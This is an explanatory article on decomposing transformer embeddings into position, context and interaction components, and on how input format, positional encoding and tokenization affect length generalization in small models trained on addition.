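# What decomposing transformer embeddings shows about arithmetic and input format

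## How a transformer reads an addition problem

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer converts text into vectors (long lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. The numbers in these vectors have no labels, so researchers look for ways to split the vectors into parts. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) uses averages to split each vector into a part that depends on its position in the text, a part that depends on the text as a whole, and a remainder. In models trained on ordinary text, the position part changed smoothly along the text. In a small model trained only on addition, it formed blocks, and that model also failed on numbers of a length absent from its training data.

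Addition is convenient for testing models because a program can generate the problems and check the answers exactly. In 3812+98=3910, for example, the operands are the numbers being added, 3812 and 98. In the units column, 2+8=10, so we write 0 and add 1, called the carry, to the tens column. The tens column then gives 1+9+1=11, so we write 1 and carry 1 to the hundreds column, where 8+1=9 produces no further carry.

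### From characters to vectors

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. In most small arithmetic models each token is a single character, so 3812+98=3910 is twelve tokens. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a typical example, NanoGPT, which is a lightweight implementation of the GPT design. The model had six layers, vectors of 384 numbers and about 10.6 million parameters.

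Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the token embedding, which the model learns in training. Both 8s in the problem have the same token embedding, although one is in the hundreds place and the other in the units place. Each layer takes one vector per position and returns one of the same size, which becomes the input to the next layer. In the wider sense, an embedding is any of these vectors at any layer, which many papers call a "hidden state". Song and Zhong write $h^{(\ell)}_{c,t}$ for the embedding at position $t$ of sequence $c$ after layer $\ell$, where layer 0 is the input.

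*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes the two stages of a layer in detail. Attention mixes information across positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each stage adds its result to the vector already at that position. Only attention moves information between positions, so the 2 of 3812 and the 8 of 98 can be combined only through attention.

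Attention works as follows. The layer multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This number is the attention score, and the full table of scores is the QK matrix. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position $i$ receives the weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so the equals sign at position 8 receives values only from positions 1 to 8.

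The model produces the answer one token at a time. A final matrix and a softmax convert the last layer's embedding at the equals sign into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. In a well-trained model, "3" gets nearly all the probability. The program appends the 3, the embedding at position 9 then yields the 9, and so on until the answer is complete. The model has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit. If 3812 were 3912, the sum would be 4010, because the carry that starts in the units column would reach the thousands.

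### How position enters

The score depends on $i$ and $j$ only through the vectors themselves. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) explains that shuffling the inputs of plain attention therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. This matters a lot for arithmetic, since 3812 and 8213 contain the same digits in different orders. The causal mask provides some information about order, and models without any position encoding can work surprisingly well, but most designs supply position explicitly.

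Absolute position encoding adds a different vector for each position to the token embedding before the first layer, so the two 8s, at positions 2 and 7, enter that layer with different vectors. Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sines and cosines with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$ tokens. They also tried a table of learned vectors, one row per position, and got nearly identical results in translation. But if no training string goes past position 12, row 13 of a learned table holds nothing useful. The sinusoidal formula gives a vector for any position, though Li points out that the rest of the model may not be able to use it.

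Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, took a different route. Their rotary position encoding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the token embeddings, so the two 8s start out identical. It acts inside attention, where it splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, like a point on a clock face, by an angle proportional to its position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the usual speeds: the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel, and only their difference survives:

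$$(R^i q_i)^\top (R^j k_j) = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

In the example, the units digits are at positions 4 and 7, so the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 4 and 7 radians, and the attention score depends on the difference of 3. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes the move from fixed sinusoids to the learned tables of GPT-2 and BERT, and then to RoPE, now the standard choice. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) warns, based on practical studies, that a RoPE model may accept longer sequences without using distant tokens effectively.

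### Position and place

A token's position is where it stands in the string, counted from the left. A digit's place is whether it counts units, tens, hundreds and so on within its number. School addition matches digits by place. In 3812+98, it adds the 2 and the final 8 because both are units, even though they are at positions 4 and 7.

In 3812+98, the units digits are at positions 4 and 7. Adding a 5 to the front of the first operand moves them to positions 5 and 8, while adding a 1 to the front of the second operand instead puts them at 4 and 8. Neither change affects their place value. Relative encodings such as RoPE help with the longer first operand, because the distance between the units digits is still 3, but not with the longer second operand, which increases the distance to 4. When a causal model reads numbers of varying length, its embedding at the leading 3 of 3812 cannot encode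 that the 3 counts thousands, because the mask hides the digits that follow. That information is available only at later positions. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) hypothesizes that working out place values is harder for transformers than the addition itself, and tests position labels that restart with each number.

### The same sum in different formats

How hard it is to work out a digit's place value from its position depends on the input format, which is how the problem is turned into a sequence of tokens. The table shows the example in six formats. Its last column gives the positions of the units digits of the first operand, the second operand and the answer. In the first four rows, every character is a token, including spaces. In the last two, dots mark the token boundaries.

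| Format | The problem | Units digits at |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3812+98=3910 | 4, 7, 12 |
| Reversed output | 3812+98=0193 | 4, 7, 9 |
| Zero-padded | 3812+0098=03910 | 4, 9, 15 |
| Space-separated | 3 8 1 2 + 9 8 = 3 9 1 0 | 7, 13, 23 |
| Three-digit tokens, cut from the left | 381 · 2 · + · 98 · = · 391 · 0 | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three-digit tokens, cut from the right | 3 · 812 · + · 98 · = · 3 · 910 | 2, 4, 7 |

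Reversed output puts the units digit of the answer first. The reason for trying it, according to Lee and colleagues, is that each new digit then depends only on the two operand digits in the same place and the carry from the place before. The 0 comes from the 2 and the 8, and the 1 after it comes from the 1, the 9 and a carry. Some researchers also reverse the operands. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) write 347+231=578 as 743+132=875.

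Zero-padding adds leading zeros to bring every operand to one fixed width and the answer to its own fixed width, so that each decimal place keeps the same position. This holds only as long as the widths stay the same. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026; OOD means out-of-distribution) compares 49+07=056 with 049+007=0056. The sum is the same, but the units digits of the operands move from positions 2 and 5 to 3 and 7. Separators such as spaces also move digits apart, and in larger models they are used to make the tokenizer give each digit its own token.

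A large model's tokenizer may group digits in odd ways. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which merges frequent runs of characters into single tokens. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that this made GPT-3's number tokens haphazard: one three-digit number might have its own token and the next might not. The later tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three from the left, unless commas, as in 3,812, force grouping from the right. The direction matters when the answer has more digits than the operands. In 9912+98=10010, splitting from the left gives 991 · 2 for the longer operand and 100 · 10 for the answer, so the last token covers one place in the operand but two in the answer. Splitting from the right gives 9 · 912 and 10 · 010, whose last tokens cover the same three places.

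One-digit and three-digit tokens are both in use. Baeumel and colleagues list Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 among the models that read digit by digit and Llama 3 among those with multi-digit tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) puts OpenAI's open models in the multi-digit group too. For Anthropic's closed Claude models, the evidence is indirect. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that, for two of them, the token count rises at the first, fourth and seventh digits of a long number, and so on, as expected if they split numbers into groups of three from the left. Token length also changes the task. To produce 391, a model with three-digit tokens has to pick one of a thousand options in a single step, while a digit-by-digit model picks one of ten options three times.

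### New problems and new lengths

In-distribution testing uses new problems from the same source as the training data. For example, a model trained on operands of five to ten digits is tested on other sums with operands in that range. Length generalization means answering correctly when the numbers are shorter or longer than those in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical protocol for binary addition. It trains models on operands of fewer than 20 digits, tests them on operands of 20 to 60 digits, and counts an answer as correct only if every digit and the end marker are right.

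Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) note in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that researchers treat length generalization as a sign that a model has learned an algorithm rather than a shortcut tied to certain lengths. In-distribution scores are much weaker evidence. Shintani illustrates this with the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. The result in each column depends on two digits and an incoming carry, which gives 10×10×2=200 local rules. If a random fifth of the sums is held out, the rest still contain every rule, so a lookup table of local rules scores 100 percent on the held-out sums. The test does not show whether a model could find the right digits in a longer string.

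In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) gave early evidence that format matters. They trained a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained language model, on only 1,000 additions at a time and varied the notation. With ordinary numerals, which T5's tokenizer splits irregularly, accuracy was zero from five digits upward. Putting spaces between the digits helped, but accuracy still fell to zero at 15 digits. Zero-padding kept accuracy at about 20 percent at that length. When they wrote the place next to each digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy stayed close to 100 percent up to 15 digits. Their explanation was that digits of the same place appear at different positions in different examples, which forces the model to count.

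The effect of notation depended on scarce training data. With ten million examples, almost every notation passed 99.9 percent accuracy on 30-digit addition, and even ordinary numerals had an error of only 2.1 percent. Numbers longer than those in training were a more persistent problem. Models trained on up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit problems, even at 3 billion parameters. But the 3-billion-parameter model could add 60-digit numbers after training on up to 50 digits. One smaller model, trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60, wrote the correct place markers from 10e60 down to 10e38 and then skipped to 10e27.

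Scores like these show that format matters, but not what it changes inside the model. Two models could both answer 99 percent of familiar problems correctly even if the embeddings of one follow position and those of the other follow place value. Song and Zhong left the effect of input format on the geometry of embeddings to future work. The question is what we can learn from a model's vectors about the format of its training data, and whether we can use them to predict that the model will fail at a new length.

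## Splitting embeddings into position, context and interaction

Averages over thousands of embeddings are easier to interpret than a single embedding. Song and Zhong run many sequences of equal length through a model and arrange the embeddings from one layer in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. Averaging down a column keeps what the sequences share at that position, and averaging along a row keeps what is common to the whole sequence.

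### Two averages and a remainder

With $C$ sequences of $T$ tokens each, and with the layer index left out, the decomposition of an embedding is

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

where

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The vector $\mu$ is the overall mean. The position component $\text{pos}_t$ is the same for every sequence, and the context component $\text{ctx}_c$ is the same at every position of its sequence. The interaction component $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is what remains after subtracting the other three. Song and Zhong typically used about 6,400 sampled sequences to estimate the averages over the whole corpus.

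The equation holds for any table of vectors, even one filled with random numbers, because the last term absorbs any difference. The findings about transformers therefore concern the size and shape of the parts, rather than the equation itself.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with plain numbers in place of vectors. Take two sequences with two positions each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sequence mean |
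|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sequence B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Position mean | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Subtracting the overall mean of 5 from the mean for each position (3 and 7) gives position components of −2 and 2. Subtracting it from the mean for each sequence (2 and 8) gives context components of −3 and 3. For sequence A at position 1, the overall mean and the two components add up to 5 − 2 − 3 = 0. The actual value is 1, so the remainder is 1. The other three remainders are −1 (A, position 2), −1 (B, position 1) and 1 (B, position 2). The last entry of the table, for B at position 2, is therefore the sum 5 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 11.

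The remainders are nonzero because position has a different effect in each sequence. Going from position 1 to position 2 adds 2 in sequence A but 6 in sequence B. The position components capture only the average step, 4. If both steps had been 4, every remainder would be zero.

This decomposition is a two-way analysis of variance, the standard way to separate the effects of two factors, such as fertiliser and field on crop yield. With only one measurement per combination, that method cannot distinguish interaction from measurement noise. A transformer's embeddings have no measurement noise, since the same text gives the same vectors each time, but each sequence still appears only once at each position. Everything specific to a given sequence at a given position therefore ends up in the interaction component. For example, if one addition problem has a 2 at position 4 and another has a 7, that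 difference goes almost entirely into the interaction component.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, used a design that reveals more about the remainder. Their two factors were the word and its grammatical class, for example "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and each combination occurred at least ten times. They split the occurrences in half and counted only the structure that both halves shared, which removes most of the noise from differing sentences. In six language models, the word-by-class interaction was close to zero at layer 0. At the deepest layer, it made up 10 to 24 percent of the structure for nouns and verbs. They then removed each word's average and the direction shared by all noun-verb differences, and trained a linear classifier on what was left. In the largest model of each family, the classifier still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with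 90 and 94 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

We name each component for how we compute it, and the same kind of information may also be present elsewhere in the embedding. For example, removing the position component removes only the average effect of position, so other information about position may remain.

### What centring guarantees

Subtracting $\mu$ centres the components, which means that the position components sum to zero over all positions and the context components sum to zero over all sequences. It follows that the inner products between the two sets also sum to zero:

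$$\sum_{c,t} \text{pos}_t \cdot \text{ctx}_c = \Big(\sum_t \text{pos}_t\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_c \text{ctx}_c\Big) = 0$$

The remainders also sum to zero along every row and column, so the squared sizes of the position, context and remainder parts add up to the total squared deviation from the overall mean. In the example, the four entries differ from that mean by −4, −2, 0 and 6, and their squares sum to 56. Position accounts for 16 of that, context for 36 and the remainders for 4.

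Position components need not be at right angles to context components, even when their inner products sum to zero. In the example, the four products are 6, −6, −6 and 6, but the components are plain numbers, so they all lie on one line. The cosine similarity of each pair, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, is therefore 1 or −1, whereas a right angle would give 0. Vectors with hundreds of entries have room for position and context to lie in separate directions, but whether they do in a trained model has to be tested empirically.

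### Measuring smoothness

The Gram matrix is the table of cosine similarities between the position components of every pair of positions:

$$G_{t,t'} = \frac{\text{pos}_t \cdot \text{pos}_{t'}}{\lVert \text{pos}_t \rVert \, \lVert \text{pos}_{t'} \rVert}$$

The position component is smooth if it changes little from one position to the next. Neighbouring cells of this table then hold similar values, and a heat map of the table shows gradual shading. A sudden change between two positions produces a sharp edge.

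To put a number on this, Song and Zhong apply the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses on blocks of an image. The transform rewrites a matrix as a weighted sum of wave patterns, each the product of a cosine wave running down the rows and another running across the columns. Slow waves suffice for soft shading, but sharp edges need fast ones. Let $\hat{G}_{k,l}$ be the weight of the pattern that combines the $k$-th slowest wave down with the $l$-th slowest across. The low-frequency share is

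$$r_K = \frac{\sum_{k,l \le K} \hat{G}_{k,l}^2}{\sum_{k,l \le T} \hat{G}_{k,l}^2}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a few slow waves reproduce nearly the whole matrix.

Suppose a model has only four positions, with position components $v, v, -v, -v$ for some fixed vector $v$. The components change abruptly once, in the middle, and $r_2$ is 73 percent. If the components are $v, -v, v, -v$ instead, they change sign at every step and $r_2$ drops to 2 percent. Both sets lie on a single line through $v$, so counting dimensions would not distinguish the mostly low-frequency set from the mostly high-frequency one.

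Smoothness implies both, and this is the content of Song and Zhong's Theorem 1. The theorem uses raw inner products instead of cosines, so $G$ now stands for the table of $\text{pos}_t \cdot \text{pos}_{t'}$. First they mirror $G$ at its edges to get a matrix $\tilde{G}$ of twice the width and height, which avoids an artificial jump where the table ends. Then they measure how abruptly its entries change:

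$$(\Delta^{(1,1)}\tilde{G})_{a,b} = T^2\left[(\tilde{G}_{a,b} - \tilde{G}_{a-1,b}) - (\tilde{G}_{a,b-1} - \tilde{G}_{a-1,b-1})\right]$$

The formula compares the step from one row to the next in column $b$ (the first round bracket) with the same step one column earlier (the second).

Repeating this operation $m$ times gives $\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde{G}$, the discrete counterpart of taking $m$ derivatives in each direction. Let $F_k$ be the matrix whose columns are $k$ slow cosine waves. The theorem states that some $k \times k$ matrix $B$ satisfies

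$$\frac{1}{T}\left\lVert G - F_k B (F_k B)^\top \right\rVert_{\text{op}} \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m} \left\lVert \Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde{G} \right\rVert_{\max}$$

The left side is the error from replacing $G$ with a matrix built from only $k$ slow waves, which therefore has at most $k$ dimensions. The norm on the left is the most the error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1, and the norm on the right is the largest entry. With $k=10$ and $m=2$, the factor in front is 6/6400, or about 0.001. If the second-order differences stay around 1, ten slow waves approximate $G$ very closely.

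The proof works because taking differences amplifies high-frequency waves more than low-frequency ones, so a matrix whose differences stay small must have only small high-frequency components. Each round of differencing amplifies frequencies above $k$ by a factor of at least $8k$. The proof also requires the rows of $G$ to sum to zero, which centring guarantees.

The theorem works in one direction only, so a broken Gram matrix does not show that the position component needs many dimensions. In the sequence $v, v, -v, -v$, with $v$ of length 1, the expression in square brackets equals 4 at the abrupt change. If the same jump occurred in a sequence of 512 positions, multiplying by $T^2$ would give about a million. The bound would still be true, but it would be useless because it would allow an error far larger than $G$ itself.

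### The position component in language models

Song and Zhong took these measurements on GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and on a NanoGPT that they trained on Shakespeare's plays with one character per token. BERT predicts masked words from the text on both sides, while the others predict the next token. BLOOM encodes position with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens as they get farther apart.

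| Model | Position encoding | Estimated dimensions of the position component | Cosine between position and context | Low-frequency share on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | learned table | 7.9 | – | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | learned table | 11.4–11.7 | 0.04–0.05 | 99.5% |
| BERT | learned table | 12.5–12.6 | 0.04–0.05 | 70.2% |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.0–10.2 | 0.15–0.16 | 95.6% |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 8.7–9.4 | 0.19–0.32 | – |

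The dimension estimates count the directions that stand out from noise. They are averages over layers, and a range means that the figure varied with the dataset. Estimates of around 8 to 13 are very low, given that the embeddings have between 384 and 4,096 entries. Plotted along their two main directions, the position components formed a continuous curve, often a spiral, a parabola or a U. The estimate hardly depended on the kind of text. GPT-2's average was 11.4 on web pages and 11.5 on GitHub code, which supports the reading that the position components reflect position and not subject matter.

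The context component reflects subject matter. In GPT-2, the context components of two passages from the same web document had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages from different documents.

The relative size of the position component is less certain. Song and Zhong measure it with the relative norm, which compares the spread of the position components along their strongest direction with the spread of the centred embeddings along theirs. In the revised paper it ranges from 0.84 for GPT-2 down to 0.07 for Llama 2 on Wikipedia text. The 2023 version gave GPT-2 an average of only 0.31, with values falling from 0.81 at layer 0 to 0.03 after the last layer. GPT-2 is well above Llama 2 in both versions, but the exact values warrant caution. The relative norm is also not a share of the total variance, since it ignores all but the strongest direction.

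A few "rogue" dimensions with very large values may also have distorted the Llama 2 figures. Houghton and colleagues warn that such dimensions can dominate measurements like these, and they rescale every dimension before decomposing. Two Llama 2 results are consistent with this explanation, though Song and Zhong did not test it. The first is stable rank, a second measure of dimension, which divides the total squared size by the squared size along the strongest direction. It was almost exactly 1 in most layers, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the position component in those layers. The second is that the context components of passages from the same document had an average cosine of 1.00.

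#### How close to orthogonal?

Random directions are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so a small cosine can arise by chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the 0.04 to 0.05 measured for GPT-2 and BERT is a little above chance. In Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.01 and the measured 0.19 to 0.32 is many times higher, so "nearly orthogonal" fits Llama 2 much less well than the other two models.

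Song and Zhong call these numbers averages in their table caption but define the measure in the text as the maximum over all pairs. Averages seem more plausible. Among millions of random pairs in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine would be around 0.2, so a maximum of 0.05 would be surprisingly low.

Houghton and colleagues found a similar mix in their decomposition. The direction separating nouns from verbs contained less than 1 percent of the squared size of the word effect, though this was still several times what a random direction would contain. The interaction overlapped much more. For nouns and verbs, 11 to 24 percent of it lay in directions that the word and class effects already used, compared with at most 6 percent by chance.

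#### How smooth is normal?

The low-frequency shares in the table come from text unlike the training data, such as Wikipedia articles for NanoGPT and code for GPT-2. GPT-2 and BLOOM are almost perfectly smooth, but BERT reaches only 70 percent. Song and Zhong suspect that its training objective is the cause, since BERT reads in both directions. BERT is still a useful model, so a fairly low share doesn't by itself indicate a problem. A fair comparison for the addition models is a GPT-type model trained on text.

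Song and Zhong suggest, but do not test, that trained models are smooth because neighbouring words matter most for predicting text, and smooth position components make it easy for attention to favour nearby positions. Something similar seems to happen with images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used a million images to extract position information from DINO, a vision transformer. This information took up many dimensions in the early layers and only about two in the last ones. But the image tokens stayed smoothly arranged even without the position information, so position is not the only possible source of smoothness.

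#### Position without a position vector

Llama 2 and BLOOM don't add a position vector to the token embeddings, and the position component is almost absent at layer 0 but appears after the first layer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) traced where it comes from in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in several variants, including one with RoPE and one with no position encoding. They used the same averages as Song and Zhong but split the embeddings into only two parts: the mean at each position, which equals $\mu + \text{pos}_t$, and the remainder.

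After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position means. Deeper in the network, every position had its own. To test whether the later positions' means depend on the first four, Dong and colleagues removed the position means of those four tokens inside attention. In the model without position encoding, the position means beyond token 256 then no longer resembled the originals (cosine −0.18), and the model could no longer predict text. Removing the other part of the same four tokens' embeddings changed almost nothing. In the RoPE model, removing the whole position mean did moderate damage, but removing only $\text{pos}_t$ and keeping $\mu$ was as destructive as in the other model.

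This is stronger evidence than a plot of averages, because it shows that the model's later computation depends on the component. It also shows how unusual the first tokens are. Models often give much of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink, and Song and Zhong left that token out of their measurements because it distorts them. When Dong and colleagues removed the position means from the queries and keys, the sink largely disappeared, so they attributed the sink to position information.

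*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports an experiment that complicates this. Many models begin every text with a special start token. Moving it to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models also moved the sink to position 8, so the sink depended on the token. The two results are compatible because, if every sampled text begins with the same start token, the average at the first position mixes the effects of token and position, and averaging cannot separate them. The same problem arises wherever a format puts the same symbol at the same position in every sequence, such as a plus sign between fixed-width operands.

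### Four terms in the attention score

An attention plot shows how much weight each token gives to earlier tokens, but not why. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes this gap as the starting point for a growing line of research. The decomposition partly explains the weights, because the score before softmax is a product of two embeddings that we can multiply out.

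Write $W$ for the product of a head's query and key matrices, divided by the usual square root. Set $\mu$ aside for the moment, and let $\text{cvec}_t$ be the sum of the context and interaction components at position $t$. Each embedding is then $\text{pos}_t + \text{cvec}_t$, and the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \text{pos}_i^\top W\, \text{pos}_j + \text{pos}_i^\top W\, \text{cvec}_j + \text{cvec}_i^\top W\, \text{pos}_j + \text{cvec}_i^\top W\, \text{cvec}_j$$

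The first term depends only on the two positions, so it is the same for every text. The last depends on the text's content, and the middle two depend on both position and content. *DeBERTa* (2020) earlier used the same four-way split to design a model that stores content and position in separate vectors and keeps every term except position-to-position. Song and Zhong apply the split to models that were not designed to separate content from position.

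Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so terms that add up in the score multiply in the attention weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this to describe heads in a model's first layer. Each head has a fixed positional profile, which content scales up or down. Some profiles favour nearby tokens, some fall off slowly with distance and some are flat.

Putting the overall mean back adds three terms. Two are the same for every $j$, so softmax cancels them. The third, $\mu^\top W (\text{pos}_j + \text{cvec}_j)$, varies with $j$, so it does not cancel. Song and Zhong compared plots with and without the mean and found that it made little difference to the interpretation.

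Song and Zhong's main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains the tokens A B and later another A, the head attends from the second A to B, which helps the model predict B again. They gave GPT-2 a repeated string of eight random tokens and split the scores of three heads.

- A head in layer 0 attended to earlier copies of the same token, and the content term dominated.
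- In layer 2, a head attended to the few tokens just before the current one. Here the position term dominated.
- A layer 5 head attended to the token after the earlier copy, which is the one to predict next. Its pattern looked like the first head's, shifted by one position.

In a string that repeats every eight tokens, the previous copy of a token is always eight positions back, so the layer 0 head's plot would look the same whether the head attends to identical tokens or always attends eight positions back. The split distinguishes these cases, because the first would have a large content term and the second a large position term. The layer 5 head works only if the embedding at B contains information about the A before it. That information varies by sequence and position, so it belongs to the interaction component, which Song and Zhong note can track previously seen tokens.

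Near-orthogonality would also help a model keep the four terms separate, because a head has only one matrix $W$ for all of them. If position and content occupy separate directions, $W$ can be a sum of four parts that each handle one term and barely affect the others. Song and Zhong prove this for an idealised case (their Theorem 2), with an error proportional to the largest cosine between the two sets of directions. They also found that in many GPT-2 heads, the large off-diagonal entries of $W$ were concentrated in about 20 directions aligned with the position component. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for Llama 2, whose cosines are much larger.

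RoPE also complicates the split because its rotation affects all four terms, so even the content term changes with the distance between two tokens. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes RoPE as modulating the content terms instead of adding position information. In such a model, position can have a substantial influence on the head even when the position term is small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the score more finely, into contributions from many pairs of learned subcomponents of the weights, which can separate different kinds of content.

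The four terms describe a score, and a large term is only correlated with what the head does for the model. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) tested how much position directions matter by deleting them. He took the directions from the learned position table for GPT-2 models. For Pythia models, which use RoPE, he averaged embeddings over sequences of random tokens, so that the sequences had only position in common. Deleting the two strongest position directions at every layer reduced the ability to continue repeated patterns by 2 to 32 percent in four of the six models, and by 68 and 88 percent in the two largest Pythia models. Wang also chose two directions based on how strongly the model's weights use them and how much more they carry position than token identity. Deleting those reduced the ability by 82 to 96 percent in all six models, so the directions that stand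 out most in the averages were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. These deletions also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, drastically so for Pythia.

For addition, the first of the four terms gives the pair of positions 4 and 7 the same score in every problem, although these positions hold the two units digits only when the operands have four and two digits, as in 3812+98. When the numbers vary in length, a head without RoPE has to get information about each digit's place from the terms that involve the context and interaction components.

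## The position component in models trained on addition

Song and Zhong ran their addition experiment twice. The model size, training time, and scores all differ between the October 2023 version of their paper and the February 2024 revision.

| | October 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 4 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Entries per embedding | 512 | 256 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 10,000 |
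| Output order | reversed | not stated |
| Accuracy at trained lengths | 100% without carries, 72% with carries | above 99% |
| Accuracy on one to four digits | 5.02% without carries, 0.00% with carries | 8.0% to 32.6%, depending on length |

With a standard GPT design, the 2023 model would have about 25 million weights and the 2024 model about 3 million. The later model also trained for a tenth as many steps, yet it did better both at trained lengths and on shorter numbers. So many settings changed between the two versions that we can't tell which change helped.

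### Two failures on short numbers

In the 2023 experiments, the training operands had five to ten digits, and the length generalization test used operands of one to four digits. Most studies test on longer numbers instead. Shorter problems have the advantage of fitting within the range of positions used in training, so an untrained row in the position table cannot explain the errors.

The carry-free result is the more informative one in the 2023 experiment. Without carries, each digit of the answer depends on only two digits, one from each operand. The model scored 100 percent on these problems at the trained lengths, so it must have added single digits correctly and found the right pairs. On problems with one to four digits, it scored 5.02 percent. The single-digit sums were the same, so it must have failed to find the matching digits or to write an answer of the right length.

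With carries, the model had not fully learned the task even at the trained lengths, but that weakness is too small to explain a score of zero. If an answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent, 72 percent accuracy on eight-digit answers corresponds to about 96 percent per digit. That per-digit accuracy would give about 81 percent on five-digit answers. Reversing the output evidently did not prevent the failure.

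The 2024 model is a cleaner case, because its accuracy in distribution was above 99 percent. Song and Zhong also give separate scores for each length, and they repeated the test with rotary encoding in place of absolute encoding:

| Digits per operand | Absolute encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 38.5% |

Rotary encoding helped at every length, and most at four digits, the length closest to the 2023 training range. With absolute encoding, accuracy was about the same at two, three and four digits, so being closer to that range made little difference. Averaged over the four lengths, accuracy was 15.4 percent with absolute encoding and 26.9 percent with rotary encoding, both far below the 99 percent that the model reached on lengths it was trained on.

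The meaning of a 10 percent score depends on the scoring rule. If every digit has to be right, 10 percent is well above chance, since always giving the most common sum of two four-digit numbers, 10,999, would be right about once in 9,000 problems. A model that scores 9.9 percent under this rule must be computing many of its answers. If each digit is scored separately, guessing digits at random would score 10 percent. The rotary model's 38.5 percent is well above chance under either rule.

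### Blocks instead of a gradient

Song and Zhong then computed the 2024 model's position components and plotted their Gram matrix. Unlike GPT-2's, this matrix was broken into patches with sharp edges. Neighbouring positions could therefore have very different average embeddings, while more distant ones resembled each other. The pattern recurred across layers, so it is not peculiar to the input.

The plots of attention scores were also fractured in many heads. These plots are not independent evidence, because each head computes its scores from the same embeddings. If the position component jumps between two neighbouring positions, the score terms that contain it will usually jump there too. The plots do show that the jumps reach the attention scores, which determine how information moves between positions, whereas a jump in a direction that every head ignored would be harmless.

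The low-frequency share of the Gram matrix was about 50 percent, compared with 99 percent for GPT-2. To judge the size of that gap, it helps to know what the measure gives for simple patterns. The 2024 model had a window of 33 tokens, exactly enough for two ten-digit operands, the two symbols and an eleven-digit answer. The following values are for 33 positions and a cutoff of $K=10$:

- If the position components are all equally dissimilar, so that neighbours are no more alike than distant positions, the share is $(K-1)/(T-1) = 9/32$, or about 28 percent.
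- If they form three uniform blocks of 11 positions, one each for the first operand, the second operand and the answer, the share is about 88 percent.

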